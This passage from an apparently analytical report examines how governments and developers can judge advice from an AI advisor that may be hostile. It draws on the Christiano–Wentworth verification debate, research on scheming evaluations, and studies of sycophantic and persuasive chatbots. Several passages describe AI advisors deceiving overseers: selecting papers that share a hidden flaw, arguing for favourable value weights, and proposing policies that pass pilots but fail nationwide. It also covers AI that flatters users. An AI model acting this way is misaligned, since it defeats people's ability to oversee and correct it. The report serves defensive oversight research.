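Suppose a minor treatment costs a clinic $20 and a major one costs it $60. Either treatment cures a mild illness, but only the major one cures a serious illness. If the clinic is liable for curing its patients, it can charge everyone $80. It has to give seriously ill patients the major treatment, and it would waste $40 of its own money by giving that treatment to the others.

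If patients can verify which treatment they received, the clinic can charge $40 for the minor treatment, which costs it $20, and $80 for the major one, which costs it $60. It earns $20 either way, so it has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. If it charged $30 and $80 instead, it would earn $10 or $20, and patients who knew the costs would expect it to recommend the major treatment too often.

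Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this theory in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, published in 2011. Liability made the market work much better, as the theory predicts, but verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting sellers build a reputation also did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

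Both conditions work by ensuring that the seller gains nothing from the wrong treatment. They therefore assume that the seller minds losing money, which may not be true of an AI advisor. Liability may still give the company that sells the advisor a reason to test it and restrict what it can do. But the company can prevent only the errors it can find, and once the damage exceeds what the company owns, further damage doesn't increase what it stands to lose.

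Doctors might check AI advice more carefully if they could be held liable for errors. But when Huang and colleagues asked the Danish physicians what they had considered in deciding whether to use the AI's result, none mentioned liability. Doctors can also only be held responsible for errors that somebody can prove. A mistake may come to light if a patient with a bacterial infection gets no antibiotic and becomes seriously ill. But if a patient without one gets an antibiotic and recovers, nobody has a reason to complain, and only a laboratory test would show that the advice was wrong.

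## Policy recommendations: few cases, no control group, disputed goals

A laboratory test can show whether a patient needed an antibiotic, and a health service can compare thousands of similar patients. Governments rarely have anything comparable for national policies. Suppose an AI advisor recommends that employers pay no payroll tax for two years on anyone they hire after a year or more out of work. Without the advice, the finance ministry would leave the tax alone. The harm is then how much worse the country does with the exemption than without it, and the ministry will struggle to find that out:

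- The country introduces the exemption once, so there is no series of results to average.
- Nobody observes the same country without the exemption. If long-term unemployment falls by 8%, an economic recovery might have reduced it by 10% anyway.
- The effects take years. Employers start paying the tax again in a worker's third year, and only then does it become clear how many of these workers they keep.
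- People disagree about what counts as success. The exemption may help the long-term unemployed at the expense of other applicants, and voters will weigh those effects differently.

Weighting experts requires many decisions with known results, and a proof checker requires an exact definition of a correct answer. The ministry has neither, so it has to judge the advisor's argument.

### Is judging advice easier than producing it?

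That would be reassuring if judging a proposal were much easier than coming up with one. Christiano, who proposed the low-stakes approach, thinks it usually is. In a discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, he points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He also finds it easier to tell that software is useful to him than to write it.

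Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from a biased sample, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He gives a counterexample: it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops.

Christiano replies that an overseer only has to judge the program they receive. If they ask for a program that stops and get one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem, they can reject it. He compares this to a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.000001 inches. The customer can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. The conservative filters for code also reject whatever they cannot confirm. A ministry that did the same would keep the baseline policy whenever it could not follow the argument for a reform,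 so it would miss some good reforms that are hard to explain.

Wentworth argues that a hostile advisor looks for wrong proposals that seem clear, so the overseer sees no reason to send them back. He says reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to do it if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answers that nobody would be competent to write papers under the same penalty either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

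A chance of spotting bad recommendations protects the ministry more when there are many decisions. Suppose the ministry has a 30% chance of spotting any one bad recommendation. If an advisor makes ten and the chances are independent, the ministry has a 97% chance of spotting at least one, and can then stop taking the advisor's advice. If the advisor makes only one bad recommendation, such as a tax reform, it has a 70% chance of going unnoticed.

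Christiano also argues that people can easily confirm many flaws they would never have found themselves. A second AI could therefore search for flaws and explain them. He looked at some entries from a contest for writing harmless-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth doubts that such examples prove much, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm. A commenter adds that confirming a particular flaw is much easier than confirming that none remain.

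As Christiano notes, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. A critic who says that the tax exemption will destroy other people's jobs has no comparable way to prove it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects most of the things in his house to have flaws that he never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best for him would not help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. He also imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. Even after it fails, the worker who built one connector cannot tell whether his part caused the failure. A government that changes taxes, benefits and interest rates in the same year would similarly struggle to tell which change caused a bad result.

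A commenter replies that a purchase only has to improve the buyer's life, even if a far more careful search would have found something better. In this report's terms, Wentworth's household goods mostly show a shortfall, since a flawed fridge usually beats having none. But their makers had no wish to hurt him, whereas a hostile advisor's tax reform could easily be worse than no reform.

### Experiments, mathematics or argument alone

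Both sides accept that some work is easier to judge than other work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by the means people have of evaluating it:

- "Number go up" research has a precise measure of success, such as how well a model predicts text.
- "Normal science", such as physics or biology, relies on experiments and formal methods like mathematics.
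- Conceptual research offers neither when someone has to evaluate it, so people can only think about it and argue. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by how much original thinking it takes. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he does not count it as conceptual research because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A claim about life in 2050 is true or false, but nobody can check it now. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because their disagreements are widespread and persistent, although he sees progress in some conceptual fields.

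Economics has data but often lacks controlled experiments, and Carlsmith gives this as a reason its results are harder to evaluate. The tax exemption involves all three kinds of evaluation. Arithmetic shows how much revenue the government loses if hiring stays the same. Data can help show how employers respond. Deciding whether the result is worth the money requires argument.

Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a colleague's research by its content alone. They often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well, and such evidence is harder to get for an AI. A ministry that has judged its own officials' proposals successfully for years may therefore do worse with proposals from an AI, because its success depended partly on the assumption that its officials were trying to give good advice.

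### A safety assessment as a policy recommendation

Declaring an AI system safe to release is also a policy recommendation, and a mistake could be irreversible. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer might wrongly conclude that a system is safe. In the plan it discusses, AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). People or agents then combine the results into a probability, and the developer releases the model if that probability is low enough.

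This work includes what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for a good answer, and people make systematic mistakes when judging the answers. Saying whether a photo contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down exact criteria, but people judge it well. Deciding how much we can infer about a strong model from an honesty test on a much weaker one is also fuzzy, and people may judge it badly without noticing.

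Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But a developer that wrongly releases a dangerous system may not be able to correct the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors would survive even without sabotage. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it, and they produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

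The assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an unnoticed assumption. To use invented numbers, suppose that scheming is as likely as not before anyone reads the papers. Each paper finds no sign of scheming, a result it would always get for an honest model and half the time for a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case none of the papers would ever detect scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and ten more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it.

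A developer could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would make shared assumptions easier to spot. But as Bowkis and colleagues note, the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. A hostile agent could pick papers that all share a mistake. An advisor could do the same to the finance ministry by supporting the tax exemption with ten studies that all rely on one model of how employers behave.

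The argument about undetected errors is partly conceptual and does not show how often such errors would occur. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to find out. In one, a team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

### Advice that people want to hear

An advisor can also distort political advice when its objective includes pleasing the user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the user about some relevant fact. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

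Suppose a minister hopes that the tax exemption will pay for itself. If she knows that the AI exaggerates the revenue by $100 million to please her, she can subtract $100 million. But in the model the AI also makes its answers depend less on the truth. If it gives much the same answer whether or not the exemption pays for itself, no subtraction will recover the missing information. A user who doesn't suspect the bias does worse, because she mistakes agreement with her politics for evidence.

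The distortion matters most when people's hopes conflict with their beliefs, for example if the minister wants the exemption to pay for itself but suspects that it won't. It is milder when hopes and beliefs agree, contrary to the common worry about echo chambers. Egorov and Sonin's *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, adds that people with such a conflict are probably the most likely to consult an AI.

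So far, measured distortions from ordinary chatbots are small. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the midterm elections, with the system's memory of past conversations on and off. In preliminary results, memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

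*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how such advice affects people's choices. The study gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks, including forecasting the stock market and deciding how far to support a public policy. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected people to move further apart. The AI apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias toward their initial leanings.

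This is good evidence about typical chatbots, but the experiment measured people's leanings, which mix what they believe with what they want. It therefore doesn't directly test the case that worries Egorov and Sonin most. They propose varying a user's stated hopes and beliefs independently to see how the AI's answers change. This test can reveal how far the answers depend on the facts, even when nobody can change the facts. But it relies on a model in which the AI aims to be accurate and to please the user, and an AI with other aims may not fit that model.

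### Advice designed to persuade

A hostile advisor would try to change the minister's mind, and AI systems are now better at this than expert debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

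The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

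The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People were poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered 707 political issues. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the most persuasive arguments in that study tended to be the least accurate.

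The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later. A ministry could therefore wait some months between hearing the advice and deciding, though this would help less if its officials talked to the advisor every day. Limiting the length of the advisor's answers would also reduce its influence, but only to about the level of a champion debater. The participants were members of the public in a paid study, and tax officials might be harder to persuade. In the first two experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

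Labelling advice as AI-generated does little to reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Views moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. That is a large improvement, but it depends on someone knowing the chatbot's goal and disclosing it truthfully, which nobody can do for an advisor whose aims are unknown.

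### Splitting up a recommendation

The ministry can reduce its dependence on the advisor's argument by breaking the recommendation into separate claims and finding the best test for each one. For the tax exemption, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Best available test | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If hiring stays the same, the exemption costs $400 million a year | Arithmetic on tax records | Days |
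| It raises the share of eligible people who find work within a year from 30% to 36% | Randomised pilot | Over a year |
| Most of them keep their jobs after the exemption ends | Longer follow-up of the same people | Over three years |
| Few of the new jobs come at the expense of other applicants | Pilot that compares whole towns | Over a year |
| The effects are similar nationwide | Staged adoption, which tests part of this | Many years |
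| The gains are worth the cost | Argument and a vote | No test settles it |

In a randomised pilot, the ministry picks half of 10,000 eligible people by lot, and employers get the exemption only for that half. Suppose 1,800 of these 5,000 people find work within a year, compared with 1,500 of the other 5,000. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it appears to show 300 extra jobs.

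But some of these people may have taken jobs that people in the other half would have got. Suppose that without the pilot, 1,600 people in each half would have found work. That makes 3,200 in total, compared with 3,300 under the pilot, so the exemption created only 100 jobs. The other half was supposed to show what happens without the exemption, but the exemption reduced the number of people in it who found work, so comparing the two halves made the policy look three times as effective as it was.

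Comparing whole towns largely solves this. The ministry picks 100 of 200 similar towns at random, offers the exemption to every eligible person in them, and compares total employment between the two groups. If a subsidised worker replaces another applicant in the same town, the total doesn't change. The ministry has to run the random draw and choose the outcome measures itself, since an advisor that controlled either could pick the towns or measures that favour its proposal.

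Staged adoption limits the harm a policy can do before its effects are known. Suppose the exemption would do $500 million of net harm a year nationwide, and it takes two years to find this out. Introducing it everywhere at once would do $1 billion of harm. If the ministry instead adds a fifth of the country each year, the harm is $100 million in the first year and $200 million in the second, or $300 million in total. This assumes that harm is proportional to the share of the country covered and that the ministry can end the exemption. If the ministry chooses the order at random, the regions still waiting also serve as a control group.

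A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless parliament renews it, so supporters of a bad exemption have to make their case again to keep it. Without the clause, the exemption stays until someone gathers a majority against it. A sunset clause helps only if parliament doesn't rely on the same advisor when deciding on renewal, so the law should state in advance which results would justify keeping the exemption. An expiry date can also distort the evidence, because employers may rush to hire while the exemption lasts, which they would have no reason to do if it were permanent.

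Some of the advisor's claims are forecasts. The ministry can record the advisor's predictions for the pilot towns alongside its own and score both against the results. A good score would be evidence about the claims the pilot tests, but a hostile advisor could still lie about the rest.

Someone also has to write the list of claims and combine the answers. If the advisor writes the list, it can leave out the claim that would fail. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some parts of a split-up task will still need difficult judgements, and that splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Combining the answers is also difficult. If the first five claims in the table each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how they are related. It would be 59% if the claims were independent, but claims about the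 same employers in the same economy are unlikely to be.

### Scale and values

The pilot cannot show effects that appear only when the whole country has the exemption. The government can pay for 100 towns out of its existing budget, but a national scheme may require higher taxes elsewhere. Unions and employers who negotiate wages nationally may ignore a pilot but respond to a national scheme. Under staged adoption, some of these effects appear as coverage grows, but they also reach the regions still waiting for the exemption, so comparing regions misses them. Once every region has the exemption, there is no control group. The best strategy for an advisor that wanted to do harm would be to recommend policies that work in a pilot and fail nationwide.

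Even if we knew all of a policy's effects, we would still have to decide whether they are good. Suppose the national scheme puts 20,000 long-term unemployed people into work, puts 12,000 other people out of work, and costs $600 million. If all jobs count equally, the country gains 8,000 jobs at $75,000 each. If a job for someone who has been out of work for a year counts double, the gain is equivalent to 28,000 jobs at about $21,000 each. One minister could reasonably reject the scheme and another could reasonably adopt it, and a pilot could not show that either was wrong.

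An untrusted advisor can argue for whichever weighting of the goals favours its proposal. The ministry can protect itself by settling the weights before it asks for advice. Otherwise the advisor may change the standard by which people judge it. For example, a minister who decided to count jobs double only after talking to the advisor would see a policy as a success when she would previously have called it an expensive mistake. Whether the advice had done any harm would then depend on which weights were used.
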